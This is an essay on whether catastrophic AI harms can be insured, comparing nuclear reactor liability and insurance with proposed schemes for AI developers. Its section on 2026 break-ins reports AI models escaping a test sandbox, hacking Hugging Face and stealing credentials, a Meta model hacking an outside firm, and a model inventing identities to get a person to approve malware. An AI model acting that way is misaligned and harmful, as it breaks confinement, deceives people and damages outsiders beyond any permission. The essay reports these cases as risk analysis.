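The sale of many reactors around 2000 comes closer to an experiment. As states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned money only from the power they sold. A regulated utility could often recover the cost of an idle reactor from its customers, but the new owners usually had to bear it themselves. The NRC, INPO and the insurers dealt with both groups, so a difference between the two groups is more likely to come from ownership and profit.

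Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), linked these changes to about a 10% improvement in operating performance, mostly because reactors shut down less often and for less time. Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), examined whether the new owners had achieved this by neglecting safety. She found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures.

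So owners' wish to keep their reactors running seems to have helped safety, or at least not harmed it. This fits the calculations in the table, in which lost output matters far more than premiums. But Hausman measured fairly common events, such as unplanned shutdowns and fires, so her results can't show whether owners took more care to prevent an accident that might happen once in 10,000 years.

### Davis-Besse

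In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid had leaked from a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel over several years. Less than half an inch of stainless steel lining was left to hold in cooling water at about 150 atmospheres of pressure. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling.

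ANI and NEIL insured the plant, it belonged to INPO, and the NRC had inspectors on site. None of these organizations stopped the corrosion, although crusted acid and rust had been visible on the vessel during refuelling in 2000. The NRC's performance indicators had shown no sign of serious trouble.

The owner, FirstEnergy, had a strong financial reason to prevent this. The plant stayed shut for two years, and repairs and replacement power cost about $600 million. But the prospect of such a loss motivates only managers who believe it could happen, and in the short run it was cheapest to keep the plant running.

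In autumn 2001 the NRC's staff wanted plants of this type to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy persuaded them to let Davis-Besse run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had agreed mainly to spare the company the cost of an earlier shutdown. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the state of the vessel, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

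The near miss shows that adding inspectors helps less when they all depend on the same company to tell them the truth. Four independent inspectors who each had a 30% chance of missing a fault would all miss it less than 1% of the time, but the chance could be close to 30% if they all relied on the same false report. One near miss in more than two decades does not prove that private inspection is useless, because nobody knows how many similar problems the inspectors caught in time.

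### When insurers make good regulators

Lawyers have argued for years about whether insurers can do a regulator's job. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that they can, pointing out that insurers, like regulators, have to work out which safety measures are worth the cost. Car insurers, for example, developed crash tests long before the federal government did and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

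Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers are seldom good at making their customers safer. Watching a customer closely is expensive, and the insurer may not get the benefit. If it spends $1 million teaching a factory's staff to prevent fires, a competitor can offer the safer factory a lower premium and take the business. Customers may resent being told what to do. The insurer may also have to pay if its safety advice is bad.

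A liability insurer can also save money without preventing any harm, by teaching customers how to win lawsuits. Trout's example is cyber insurers that hire lawyers to keep damaging information hidden after a breach.

Abraham and Schwarcz make an exception for mutuals and accept that specialised insurers can also be effective. A mutual's customers own it, so they keep the savings when losses fall. They also know the business and can tell when another member is making excuses.

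Trout argues that nuclear insurance avoids most of the usual problems. Operators can't take ANI's advice and then move to a cheaper insurer, because ANI has no competitors, and they can't go without insurance. He also expects insurers to work harder when losses are rare and enormous, because they can't wait for a few disasters and then adjust their prices. He would like AI developers to form a similar mutual.

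Some evidence from outside nuclear power supports this. In studies that Trout reviews, insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, or at best slightly more careful, while insurance against large oil spills and leaking storage tanks seemed to reduce the harm. Three Mile Island is a problem for his argument, because ANI was already insuring and inspecting plants in 1979. Trout concedes this and takes the accident as a sign that mutuals such as NEIL do better than investor-owned insurers. He may be right, but NEIL was created around the same time as INPO and stricter federal rules, so its later record can't prove that mutuals do better.

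Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, disagrees that an inspector should have a monopoly. He prefers the German system for steam boilers, in which private inspection companies compete for customers and must be neither too strict nor too lax. He credits the system with an excellent safety record, even as boiler pressures rose from about 10 bar in the nineteenth century to almost 300. But boilers are so numerous that explosions will soon expose an inspector who passes bad ones, whereas a lax reactor inspector could keep a good reputation for decades.

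Even the nuclear insurers have no financial reason to worry more about the worst accidents than about less severe disasters. ANI's liability cover pays $500 million whether the public's losses are $1 billion or $100 billion, and NEIL pays for damage to the plant but not to its neighbours. Most precautions protect both the plant and the public, as preventing a meltdown does, but some protect only the public. A filter that cleans radioactive gas as it leaves a damaged reactor would not save the plant, so NEIL would gain little by insisting on one. ANI would gain only if the filter kept the public's claims below $500 million.

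## Are AI catastrophes uninsurable in the way reactor accidents were?

Some AI catastrophes are uninsurable in the way reactor accidents were. Like the reactor accident insurers feared in 1957, an AI accident that cost the public between about $500 million and a few hundred billion dollars would exceed any private policy, but an industry and a government could pay for it together. Recent news about insurers abandoning AI mostly concerns much smaller claims. The worst disasters people fear from AI would be too large for any fund.

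| Loss to the public | Example | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a few hundred million dollars | A chatbot gives false advice | Insurers, though many now want to exclude it |
| About $500 million to a few hundred billion | An AI agent disables a region's power grid | A pool of companies and insurers, with public money for the largest losses |
| Trillions of dollars, or human extinction | An engineered pandemic | Nobody, in full |

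In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes with losses below roughly $50 billion, and almost none above that. For comparison, they estimate American losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty software update crashed computers around the world, at tens of billions of dollars. They put the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion and COVID-19 at about $20 trillion.

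The worst reactor accident in the government's 1957 study would have caused $7 billion of property damage, or about $80 billion in today's money. That was about 1.5% of US GDP in 1957, and the same share today would be about $450 billion. On either measure, the accident belongs in the middle row.

### Everyday claims

Most businesses that use AI are still insured against its mistakes, largely by accident. Insurers wrote their policies for general liability, professional errors and hacking before AI was common, so the policies don't mention it. If an accountant's AI tool miscalculates a client's tax, the accountant's ordinary policy may well pay. Insurers call this silent cover, and they have not charged for it. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which are programs that plan and take actions for a user, is silent.

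*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed one of the broadest exclusions, which would remove cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose cover for a claim merely because the plaintiff alleged that AI was involved.

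However, insurers do not have to use an exclusion that regulators have approved. AIG obtained the right to use one but said it had no current plans to do so. The 80% figure therefore shows how readily regulators let insurers exclude AI, not how many businesses have lost cover.

CSIS also counts 90 exclusions among the 112 combinations of AI harm and insurance type in a published table. This is weak evidence of a retreat by insurers. The table appears in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurers' chief executives. The report adapted the table from a 2023 document by the broker Aon that predates the current wave of exclusions. Many of the combinations would also be excluded without AI. For example, an employment policy doesn't cover patent disputes.

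Other insurers sell cover for AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers up to $50 million. Munich Re has insured AI models' performance since 2018, paying when a model makes more errors than the policy allows.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of the possible combinations. They offered cover in 53% of these, left it unclear in 27% and excluded it in 20%. The data came mostly from public marketing, so the share insurers would actually pay for is probably smaller.

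Insurance coverage doesn't closely match the recorded harms, either. Seven products cover model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, but a companion study found no case of it among 3,054 recorded incidents. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears of AI becoming uninsurable are exaggerated. They are probably right about everyday claims. Insurers also removed hacking losses from general policies, then sold separate cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to become a normal purchase. Customers seem to want separate AI insurance too. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance, and more than 90% saw a need for it. Over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more, although the researchers warn against taking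 that willingness at face value.

But a healthy market in insurance for bad tax advice would be weak evidence that insurers would cover a $10 billion accident. Reactor insurers were comfortable insuring damage to the plant, but not the worst-case harm to its neighbours.

### What a developer can buy

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, need far higher insurance limits than most of their customers. According to the *Financial Times* report that CSIS cites, OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025. Aon arranged it, and an Aon executive said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies like OpenAI.

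Insurers told Trout something similar. The premium for a few hundred million dollars of cover would be roughly 6% to 10% of the limit, and the market would probably fail for limits well above $500 million.

At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, or 0.2%, so the AI developer would pay roughly 27 to 45 times as much for each dollar of protection. Ignoring expenses, an insurer charging 10% breaks even if it pays out the full limit once every ten years, and nobody expects a catastrophe that often. The price presumably reflects lawsuits over copyright and harmful advice, plus a large margin for uncertainty about the risk.

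A frontier developer could afford this, since Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. The obstacle to cover above $500 million therefore seems to be how much capital insurers will risk on one company, which also limited the reactor pools. In 1957, those pools offered each plant more than twice as much cover, adjusted for inflation, as OpenAI has reportedly obtained.

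### The insurers' checklist

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI and rated the difficulty under each criterion as minimal, moderate or severe enough to violate the usual conditions for insurance. All the violations were among the five criteria that concern the size, frequency and predictability of losses.

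CSIS counts three violations but lists them in two ways. Both lists include the largest possible loss and the insurer's lack of information, but the third item is the average loss in one list and the frequency of losses in the other. The average loss seems more likely to be the third violation, because Jia and colleagues expect claims to become frequent enough to study in the medium term.

They were assessing AI in ordinary businesses. The same criteria can be applied, more speculatively, to a catastrophic AI loss, meaning harm to third parties too large for ordinary liability insurance to pay:

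| Criterion | Everyday AI claims | Reactor accident, 1957 | Catastrophic AI loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses happen at random | Hard to tell without testing each system | Mostly | Partly, since someone might cause one on purpose |
| Largest loss is manageable | Usually, for a single claim | No, $7 billion or more | No known maximum |
| Average loss is moderate | Ranges from hundreds of dollars to many millions | Unknown | Unknown |
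| Losses are frequent enough to study | Increasingly | No | No |
| Insurer can check the risk | With difficulty | Partly | With great difficulty |
| Premium is adequate and affordable | Harder for small firms | Affordable, but a guess | A guess |
| Limit is high enough | Often not | No | No |
| Cover fits public policy | Yes, except for deliberate abuse | Yes | Yes, with the same exception |
| Law is clear | Still developing | Varied by state | Still developing |

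Everyday claims are becoming more common, which makes them easier to insure in one respect. By one count, consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against American businesses in 2025, up 140% in a year. The amounts still vary enormously. A chatbot that invented a refund policy cost Air Canada C$812, while a solar company claims that false statements in Google's AI search results cost it $110 million. CSIS extends this range to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, but that case concerned copyright, not false output.

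Small mistakes may be getting rarer relative to use while the worst ones get worse. AIUC's analysis, which Trout and colleagues present with many caveats about the data, found that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. Over a slightly longer period, the notable cases went from wrong refunds to lawsuits over deaths. Fewer incidents per use lower an insurer's average claim cost per use, but more severe incidents raise the reserves it needs.

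A catastrophic AI loss fails mostly the same criteria for insurability that a reactor accident did in 1957. The clearest difference is that the Atomic Energy Commission opened its files to reactor insurers, while insurers have no such access to the most dangerous AI models. Anthropic, for example, restricted its Mythos model, which is very good at finding security flaws in software, to approved users. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers could not evaluate frontier models at all, because of restricted releases and public tests that are now too easy for the best models. Developers could fix part of this by giving insurers access to restricted models.

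The speed of AI progress would be a harder problem to solve. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, a customer who kept upgrading would end a one-year policy with agents able to handle tasks eight times as long as at the start. A reactor, by contrast, would run for decades on much the same design.

### One fault, thousands of claims

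Insurers worry most about accumulation, which means that one event produces claims from many customers at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI error that costs it $1 million. If the errors are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims and $100 million of losses a year, and in about 19 years out of 20 the total will be between $80 million and $120 million. Now suppose all 10,000 use the same model and the errors come from a fault in the model. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other year.

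Splitting the customers equally among three models would reduce the loss from the worst single fault to about $3.3 billion, which is still 33 times the loss in an average year. The real market is similar, since three companies supply the models for over 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

Insurers handle some correlated losses. A hurricane damages thousands of houses, but the insurer knows which houses are near the coast and can measure the wind. Leung and colleagues point out that a faulty model's strength can't be measured this way, and that it affects everyone who uses it, wherever they are. Many insurers do not ask which AI systems their customers run. The researchers found no public insurance product that covers these accumulated losses. Trout and his co-authors want insurers to sell much more AI cover, but advise them to exclude failures at the model's supplier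 for now.

Reactor insurers also faced thousands of claims from one accident, but a meltdown in Illinois would not cause another in Pennsylvania, so insurers could reduce their risk at least a little by covering more plants. An insurer that covers more users of the same AI model only increases its maximum loss.

Developers' contracts leave much of this loss with their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. If a business pays $200,000 a year and a fault in the model costs it $5 million, it can recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI, and the business or its insurer bears the remaining $4.8 million. People who never signed the contract, such as residents who lose power after an AI agent damages the grid, could still sue the developer for their full losses.

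Insurers could then make the damage worse by withdrawing coverage. After September 11 they stopped covering terrorism, which halted building projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew, investors pulled out and businesses stopped adopting AI. The estimate is loose, and a company that sells AI insurance led the report. A liability fund would pay for little of the lost growth anyway, because no one could sue for most of it.

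### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an intruder had entered its systems and stolen credentials. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its own AI. OpenAI had turned off its models' safety restrictions to test their hacking skills in an environment meant to be sealed. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that confined them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, looking for information that would help them with the test.

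CSIS reports that the models did not touch any customer data. Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents did and for $100 million of computing power to help defend the wider community. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote.

This case was useful to insurers because the victim, Hugging Face, had no contract with OpenAI over the test. That put it in the position of a reactor's neighbour and meant that OpenAI's standard limit on liability did not apply. It was also unclear whose insurance would pay. Some cyber policies cover acts by a "user", and if that means an employee or contractor, they may not cover an AI agent acting on its own. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, was already drafting exclusions for AI agents eleven days before OpenAI's announcement.

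In early August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside company during a similar test. The UK's AI Security Institute then reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. In one run, a model invented identities to persuade a person to approve a software update containing hidden malware.

Known losses are far smaller than the feared ones. Hugging Face's request is a third of OpenAI's reported insurance cover and 0.1% of a $100 billion catastrophe. The request is for help with future defences, so it does not measure damage done. CSIS concludes that none of these incidents had caused substantial harm.

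An insurer still couldn't use these incidents to price coverage for a disaster. The UK rate of about 8% comes from test runs, not ordinary use, and nobody knows what fraction of such escapes would do serious damage. If one in 1,000 did, a developer that had ten escapes a year could expect a serious accident about once a century, or once a decade if one in 100 did. The incidents do show that AI agents can harm outsiders without anyone instructing them to, which insurers previously had to accept without evidence.

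### Could developers pay for the damage themselves?

Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on which developer it is and how large the loss is.

Alphabet, which owns Google, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. At that rate, about five weeks of profit would cover a $10 billion accident, and a year's profit would cover a $100 billion one. Alphabet would also struggle to protect its wealth by putting AI in a separate subsidiary, because Google, the subsidiary that sells its AI models, also earns nearly all of Alphabet's revenue.

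OpenAI and Anthropic are in a weaker position. Investors value each at hundreds of billions of dollars, but that value depends on future profits and could collapse after a disaster. Suppose a developer valued at $500 billion has $30 billion in cash, and its model causes a $100 billion accident. It needs another $70 billion to pay the victims. If investors now think the company is worth only $50 billion, they won't provide the money, and the victims will recover $80 billion at most.

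Insurance already shows signs of strain at a much smaller scale. Anthropic paid its $1.5 billion settlement, five times the size of OpenAI's reported insurance cover, from its own funds. CSIS repeats reports that Anthropic has considered using investors' money for future settlements.

This affects how careful each company has reason to be. If a $300 billion accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a precaution that halves the chance prevents $150 million of expected harm a year. If the precaution costs $60 million a year, a company that could pay the full $300 billion would take it, but a company that could lose no more than $50 billion would not, because it would save only $25 million a year. Both calculations assume that a court would hold the developer liable, which is far from certain under current law.

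OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored setting up a captive, an insurer that a single firm owns and uses to cover itself. Google, Meta and Microsoft already use captives for some of their online risks. A captive can buy reinsurance, and it may hold money for claims that the company would otherwise spend on other things. But without reinsurance, a captive adds nothing to what the company could pay. If a developer puts $1 billion into a captive and causes $3 billion of harm, the victims get $1 billion that already belonged to the developer, and the other $2 billion would have to come from its remaining assets.

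### Losses that no fund could pay

A disaster as costly as COVID-19, at $20 trillion, would bankrupt even Alphabet. That is about 1,200 times the total Price-Anderson fund available for one accident. Even if ten companies each contributed $100 billion, they would cover only 5% of it. A government could borrow some of the rest, but the taxpayers who repaid the debt would largely be the victims themselves. If the disaster caused human extinction, there would be nobody left to compensate.

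Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but argue that insuring smaller, related accidents might make it less likely. An insurer that would owe $1 billion if an AI agent escaped and damaged a power grid would have a reason to check how the developer confines its agents. Better confinement might also prevent a much worse escape.

This could work for dangers where small and large accidents share a cause. It is less promising for a model that helps terrorists create a pandemic. Insurers have little control over criminals, as the authors acknowledge, and there may be no smaller accident beforehand to reveal that the developer's safeguards are weak.

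## What schemes have been proposed for AI developers?

Most schemes that scholars and insurers have proposed would make frontier developers pay for AI catastrophes whether or not they were careless, and would require them to insure or pool the risk. They differ on whether to cap what a developer owes and how much the government should promise to pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes instead that courts award extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been disasters. Several American bills would limit developers' liability without setting aside any money for victims.

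Cristian Trout wrote or led most of the detailed proposals. He was an independent researcher when he published the first two in 2024, but he now works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) disclosed this job and said that he had finished his research before joining and that AIUC had not funded it. Compulsory insurance would still probably create business for companies like AIUC.

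### Capped liability with compulsory insurance

In 2024 Trout proposed a rule that stays close to the nuclear model. It would apply to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might identify them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). The developer would be strictly liable for the harm, up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable. The developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or had done nothing to limit it.

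Suppose a utility buys an AI agent that disables the regional grid and does $20 billion of damage. Under ordinary law, the victims might sue both the utility and the developer and spend years arguing about who was at fault. Under Trout's rule, they would sue only the developer, and would have to prove only that the model caused the damage and how much the damage cost. Trout's rule is closer to Japanese nuclear law than to American nuclear law.

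Trout chose the developer because it can usually prevent an accident more cheaply than anyone else, particularly as models act more independently and their users understand less about them. That is plausible when an accident results from a hidden flaw in the model, but less so when it results from the utility's decision to give the agent control of the grid. If the utility didn't have to pay damages, it would have less reason to consider that decision carefully.

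He would set the cap well above what developers could pay and require them to carry insurance. He does not name a figure, but he doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful. He expects that additional liability beyond that point would only reduce their activity.

Suppose a very rich developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $300 billion accident. Halving that chance would reduce its expected liability by $100 million a year under a $200 billion cap, and by $150 million a year without a cap. The cap would therefore affect only its decisions about precautions that cost between $100 million and $150 million a year. Trout assumes that few such precautions exist but offers no evidence. Reducing AI development is also not always bad, because a company shouldn't build a model whose expected harm is greater than its benefits.

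Compulsory insurance would also help with the winner's curse. Suppose five developers estimate the chance that a new kind of model causes a disaster, and their answers range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The company with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead and to have underestimated the danger. If it has to buy insurance, it pays a premium based on the insurer's estimate instead of its own.

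Nobody sells insurance close to this scale, because the private market would probably fail for coverage well above $500 million. In 2025 Trout suggested a much smaller requirement of about $2 billion or more per developer. It would apply only to the few frontier developers and cover only specific catastrophes. Policies would have to include threats that insurers usually exclude, such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers have quoted yearly premiums of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit for smaller policies. At those rates, $2 billion of coverage would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year.

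He compares this with a law that would make many companies buy about $100 million of cover for every kind of AI harm. Insurers would compete on rough prices and learn more as claims came in. They would spend little on studying disasters, and the largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own. Trout would bar captives because they are not an independent check on the developer.

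Private insurers would not voluntarily offer $2 billion of cover, so the government would first encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they did not, it would force insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool that sells cover unavailable in the ordinary market. Trout expects the pool's premiums to be much higher than the mutual's, which gives developers a reason to form the mutual. In his 2026 article, Trout adds that insurers are already exempt from much of federal antitrust law, though the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer.

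Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied the record of cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell careful developers from careless ones well enough to charge them different prices. Trout accepts that this would be hard, but replies that insurers could still require particular safeguards. He adds that even a crude premium would rise with the size of a developer's operations and so discourage reckless expansion. However, if the premium depends only on size, a developer can't lower it by being more careful.

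The $2 billion limit has the same drawback as the reactor insurers' limit: once losses passed it, the insurer would gain nothing by keeping them from growing. The policy would also pay for only 2% of a $100 billion disaster. Trout's proposal would therefore mainly give developers a motivated inspector, and only secondarily compensate victims.

### The government as insurer

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers buy an indemnity from the government for losses that no insurer could cover, with a fee that reflects the danger. The government sold such an indemnity to reactor operators under the 1957 Price-Anderson Act, but it based the fee on the reactor's size, so an operator could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant.

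Developers would pay a fee before each large training run. A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. If a run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, for example, the fee might be $100 million.

Developers would want to understate the risk. To encourage honesty, Trout would pay the experts according to a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and answers that turn out to be more common than predicted score higher. Suppose 30% of the experts answer "1 in 1,000", but the group predicted only 20%. That answer scores the natural logarithm of 0.30/0.20, or about 0.41. If the other 70% answer "1 in 10,000", and the group predicted 80%, that answer scores about −0.13.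 An expert who expects enough of the others to be honest does best, on average, by being honest too.

The agency could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Each developer's answers would then affect only its competitors' fees, so no developer would have a reason to give low estimates unless they all agreed to do so. Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and would require that most of the experts have no stake in the result.

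Some of the money would pay for safety research through a formula that favours projects with several backers. The formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots together and squares the total. If four developers each give $1 million to a project, it receives $16 million, of which the government provides $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. Favouring shared projects makes sense because no single developer wants to pay for research that helps every developer.

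The scheme's weak point is estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The Truth Serum can encourage experts to report what they believe, but their beliefs about events that have never happened may still be wrong. For human extinction, the fee would depend almost entirely on a guess. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American agencies use to judge safety rules, the deaths of 8 billion people would count as $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that would add $80 billion to the fee, which would amount to a ban. A one-in-a-billion chance would add $80 million, which a large developer could easily pay.

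Trout acknowledges that governments could not compensate anyone after an extinction either, so this part of the fee would be a tax on danger. The usual objection to state insurance for smaller disasters is that companies keep the profits while the public bears the losses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) makes this objection and adds that few scholars support fully state-funded schemes unless the government is deeply involved in the risky activity. Trout's fee would resolve the objection if the agency set it correctly. If the fee were too low, the indemnity would be a subsidy, as the reactor indemnity may have been.

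### Layers of private and public money

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines several of these ideas in layers of insurance. Trout and colleagues suggest that private insurers pay first, then developers jointly, perhaps through a mutual insurer, and then the government. This government layer would go beyond the Price-Anderson Act, which promises no federal money for damage above the cap at a large reactor. They would also apply strict liability to certain catastrophes. Trout's co-authors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, although, according to the report, being an author does not mean endorsing every claim in it.

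Some of the private money could come from catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds are expensive because investors must put $10 billion into a trust upfront to provide $10 billion of cover, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to back many policies that are unlikely to need it at once. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market.

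The government could demand better security, more transparency and a premium in return for its promise. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of dangerous models, which no private inspector could obtain.

CSIS recommends a similar tower, built in stages. The government would first create a national database of AI incidents, then a working group of state and federal officials to find out which losses nobody insures. In CSIS's view, Congress could responsibly decide how large a federal backstop should be only after these steps. CSIS credits Trout and colleagues with a sketch of about $500 million from each company's insurance and a pool in the low tens of billions, though Trout and colleagues describe the proportions in their diagram as illustrative.

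The law would also have to define in advance which failures count, how much damage triggers the backstop and who decides. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded, and the dispute lasted until January 2024.

Staging makes sense for frequent accidents. It helps less with catastrophes, because thousands of reports about wrong refunds and leaked data would reveal little about the chance of a $100 billion disaster. CSIS also argues that if private insurers can cover AI by themselves, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. That isn't quite right, because a promise to pay can make companies less careful as soon as Congress makes it.

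*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Benjamin Gil Friedman, 2025) proposes another way to use the industry's money. As Trout and colleagues describe it, when a catastrophe would bankrupt the company at fault, the rest of the industry pays what that company cannot. If a developer with $80 billion caused $100 billion of damage, it would lose everything and the other developers would share the remaining $20 billion. Germany's reactor operators had a similar arrangement, but they owed one another only a fixed sum.

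The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Who is liable | For what | Up to what sum | Who insures | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical AI Occurrences (2024) | The developer alone | Catastrophes and near-catastrophes | A cap well above its assets | Insurers, probably in a pool | Requires insurance |
| Government indemnity (2024) | The developer alone | Uninsurable disasters | No figure | The government | Charges for each training run |
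| Narrow mandate (2025) | The developer, preferably without proof of fault | Specific catastrophes | About $2 billion or more of cover | A mutual or a forced pool | Requires insurance and bars captives |
| Shared residual liability (2025) | The developer at fault, then the others | Damage that bankrupts the developer at fault | What that developer cannot pay | The other developers | Sets the rule |
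| Layered tower (2026) | The developer, perhaps without proof of fault | Catastrophes beyond ordinary insurance | No figure | Insurers, developers and investors | Pays the excess |
| Staged backstop (2026) | Left open | Failure of a widely used model | Tens of billions, then federal money | Insurers, then the industry | Gathers data, then sets a backstop |

### Six developers instead of 95 reactors

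When fewer companies share a fund, each must promise more. The reactor operators' secondary layer is about $15 billion, or $158 million for each of 95 reactors. If six frontier developers promised the same total, each would owe $2.5 billion.

| Size of the fund | Each of 95 reactors | Each of six developers |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $158 million | $2.5 billion |
| $30 billion | $316 million | $5 billion |
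| $100 billion | $1.05 billion | $16.7 billion |

Alphabet could pay $2.5 billion with about nine days of its 2024 profit. A developer that still depends on investors would find it much harder to pay, especially just after a disaster. Spreading the payment over seven years, as reactor operators are allowed to do, would lower it to about $357 million a year, but victims would have to wait for compensation or the government would have to lend the money.

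The shares need not be equal. An owner of 20 reactors pays 20 premiums, so the nuclear fund charges large companies more. AI has no obvious equivalent of a reactor, but a law could divide the bill by computing power or revenue. A developer with half of the total would then owe $7.5 billion, and the other five, with a tenth each, would owe $1.5 billion apiece. Dividing the bill this way would also make it easier for a new company to enter the market.

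With so few members, one bankruptcy matters a great deal. If the developer at fault could pay nothing and the others had to cover its share, each of them would owe $3 billion instead of $2.5 billion. Among 95 reactors, one missing payment would add less than $2 million to each of the other shares.

On the other hand, members of a small group have much more reason to watch each other. Suppose each developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the $15 billion fund. Halving that chance at one developer would save each of its competitors $1.25 million a year on average. If reactors carried the same risk, halving it at one reactor would save the owner of a single other reactor only $79,000 a year.

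A team of inspectors that cost $3 million a year and halved the risk at one developer would save the six developers $7.5 million in total, but none of them would pay for it alone. They would need a joint body, as the reactor operators do. That body would have to inspect companies that compete directly for customers and guard their methods closely. Six companies could also agree fairly easily to keep bad news quiet.

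A shared fund does less to make the developer itself careful. The company at fault would pay a sixth of the $15 billion fund, so halving its own risk would also save it only $1.25 million a year. Shared residual liability would give it a stronger incentive, because it would have to spend everything it owned before the others paid anything. If a developer with $80 billion had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, halving that chance would save it $40 million a year. Each of the other five companies would save $2 million a year, so they would also have more reason to watch it than under the fund.

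### Punitive damages for near misses

The schemes discussed so far collect most of the money for a catastrophe afterward, or charge developers beforehand based on someone's estimate of the risk. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that courts collect the money earlier, when a dangerous practice causes a smaller accident.

Weil starts from the same problem as Trout. He writes in Noema that a company already bankrupted by a disaster has no financial reason to care whether the disaster gets worse. But a cap like Trout's fits badly with Weil's aim of making developers pay for all the harm they can be expected to cause, including harm too large for anyone to pay for afterwards.

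Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes that courts treat training and releasing unpredictable models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, and apply strict liability. Under current law, victims usually have to prove that a developer was careless by naming a reasonable precaution it failed to take, and not building the model at all doesn't count as one. Weil would also add punitive damages when the accident was a sign of a larger, uninsurable danger.

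Suppose a developer confines its AI agents poorly. As a result, they break into ten companies a year, doing $10 million of damage each time, and there is also a 1% chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $10 billion a year. If the developer has $50 billion of assets, its own expected losses are much smaller:

- the break-ins cost it $100 million a year;
- the chance of losing everything costs it $500 million a year;
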